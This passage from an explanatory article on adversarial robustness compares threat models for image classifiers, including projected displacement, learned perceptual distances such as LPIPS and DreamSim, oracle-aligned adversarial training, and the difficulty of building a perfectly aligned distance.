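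Replacing the entire photograph is also easy to detect. Attackers look for the smallest edit that succeeds, but the experiment includes no small edits that change the class.

Muthukumar and colleagues then measured the robust accuracy of six ImageNet networks at 16/255. They attacked each photograph with ordinary AutoAttack and moved the result back into the region that satisfied both limits. Compared with the L-infinity limit alone, using both limits raised the best network's accuracy from 25% to 32% and another network's from 4% to 17%.

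Part of this rise may come from a weaker attack. AutoAttack searched the original ball, and moving its result into the smaller region afterwards could undo a successful attack even if that region contained other errors. Muthukumar and colleagues acknowledge that attacks designed for the new region would give a more accurate, and lower, estimate of robust accuracy. They set the limit on projected displacement to 16/255, or 0.063, instead of 1. With β at 1/2, a change can go only about 3% of the way towards any selected image of another class. A smaller β would shrink the region and could raise the true robust accuracy but not lower it, so the figures depend on a setting that nobody has checked against human labels.

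A variant counts only changes to the object, which a separate segmentation model picks out. In one example, a change to the background scored 1.4 under the original method and zero under the variant. The variant adds useful information about the true class, provided the segmentation is right and the background doesn't help to identify the object.

### Distances learned from human judgements

LPIPS, which Richard Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, feeds two images through a trained image network and compares the activity in its layers. Its designers fitted the weights of the comparison to people's judgements of which distorted image looked closer to an original. Muthukumar and colleagues call DreamSim, which followed in 2023, the leading measure of this kind and say its makers tuned it on a large set of human similarity judgements.

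A perceptual threat model allows any change that keeps this learned distance below a limit. It can permit a slight blur that changes many pixels and forbid a small edit that people notice. Unlike the other methods, it draws on human judgements of altered images, although people judged how similar the images looked, not which class they belonged to. A single limit on visual similarity would be too strict for some classes and too loose for others. A hen and an ostrich look very different but are both birds, while two breeds of dog may look alike but be separate ImageNet classes.

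Attackers can also target the perceptual distance itself. A neural network computes it, so they can calculate its gradient with respect to the pixels, as they do for a classifier. One kind of attack makes an invisible change that produces a large distance. For a threat model, a visible change of class that produces a small distance is worse. An attack on a classifier within a perceptual limit will tend to find such flaws, though it isn't designed to, because it searches for the most damaging image within that limit. Muthukumar and colleagues say that all neural perceptual distances are vulnerable to attack.

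Researchers have responded with more robust perceptual distances. LipSim (2023) has a proof that its distance changes only slightly when the pixels move within an L2 ball. This blocks attacks that make tiny changes, but it again relies on the assumption that nothing important changes inside a small norm ball.

Learned distances are also harder to compute with. The regions they define have irregular shapes, so an attacker can bring a perturbation back into the allowed region only approximately and with more computation. Projected displacement defines a region with flat boundaries, and an attacker can bring a perturbation back inside just by rescaling it.

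### Changing the target label

Another approach keeps a large ball but doesn't assume that every image inside it has the original label. Sravanti Addepalli and colleagues did this in 2022 with oracle-aligned adversarial training, which they applied to CIFAR-10 at budgets up to 16/255. They wanted the model to keep its answer when a perturbation would not change a person's answer, and to match the person's new answer when it would.

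During training, some attacks include a penalty on LPIPS distance, which discourages changes to the picture's appearance. Other attacks lack this penalty and may change what the picture shows. For these, the training target blends the model's predictions for the original image and for a strongly attacked one, so the model is not forced to keep predicting the original label. Addepalli and colleagues reported better robust accuracy than earlier defences at both 8/255 and 16/255.

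For an image halfway to another class, the blended target is more plausible than a copied label. But the target comes from the model, so it has the same circularity as the adaptive budgets. If the model misclassifies an attacked cat as a dog, the new target partly reinforces the mistake. Robust accuracy at 16/255 can't be used to detect this, because it also relies on the original labels.

### How hard is a perfect distance?

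Tramèr and colleagues prove that a fully aligned distance is as hard to build as a perfect classifier by showing that each can be used to build the other. For handwritten digits, an aligned distance puts every image closer to all images of the same digit than to any image of another digit. Someone who has such a distance can classify a new image by comparing it with one labelled example of each digit and choosing the nearest. The example of the same digit is always the nearest, so the answer is always correct. Conversely, someone with a perfect classifier can build an aligned distance by setting the distance between two images to 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 if it doesn't.

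This is why better distances tend to rely on classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour rule became accurate only when Park and colleagues replaced pixels with a trained network's internal features. Those features already largely separate the classes, and a distance built from them repeats the network's mistakes.

The lemma rules out an easy way to achieve perfect alignment, but a robustness test needs only a region around each test image that lies within the image's class. Distances outside that region don't matter. An L-infinity ball of 1/255 probably meets this condition for nearly every clear photograph, although L-infinity is badly misaligned over the whole space. A partly aligned distance is useful if it allows more harmless changes than a small ball does without also allowing changes of class. Projected displacement does this for noise and blur, at least compared with replacing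 the whole picture.

An evaluator who makes the region too small misses some of the model's errors, but a region that is too large again includes inputs with false labels. When the class boundary is uncertain, a smaller region is therefore safer for training and for scoring individual answers, as long as nobody treats the result as proof of robustness to larger changes.

People can check a proposed region without labelling everything in it. Researchers could repeat the labelling study of attacked CIFAR-10 photographs on both a norm ball and a proposed replacement, to see whether the replacement produces fewer false labels for the same number of genuine errors. They would also need to search each region for images that people label differently from the original but the network does not.
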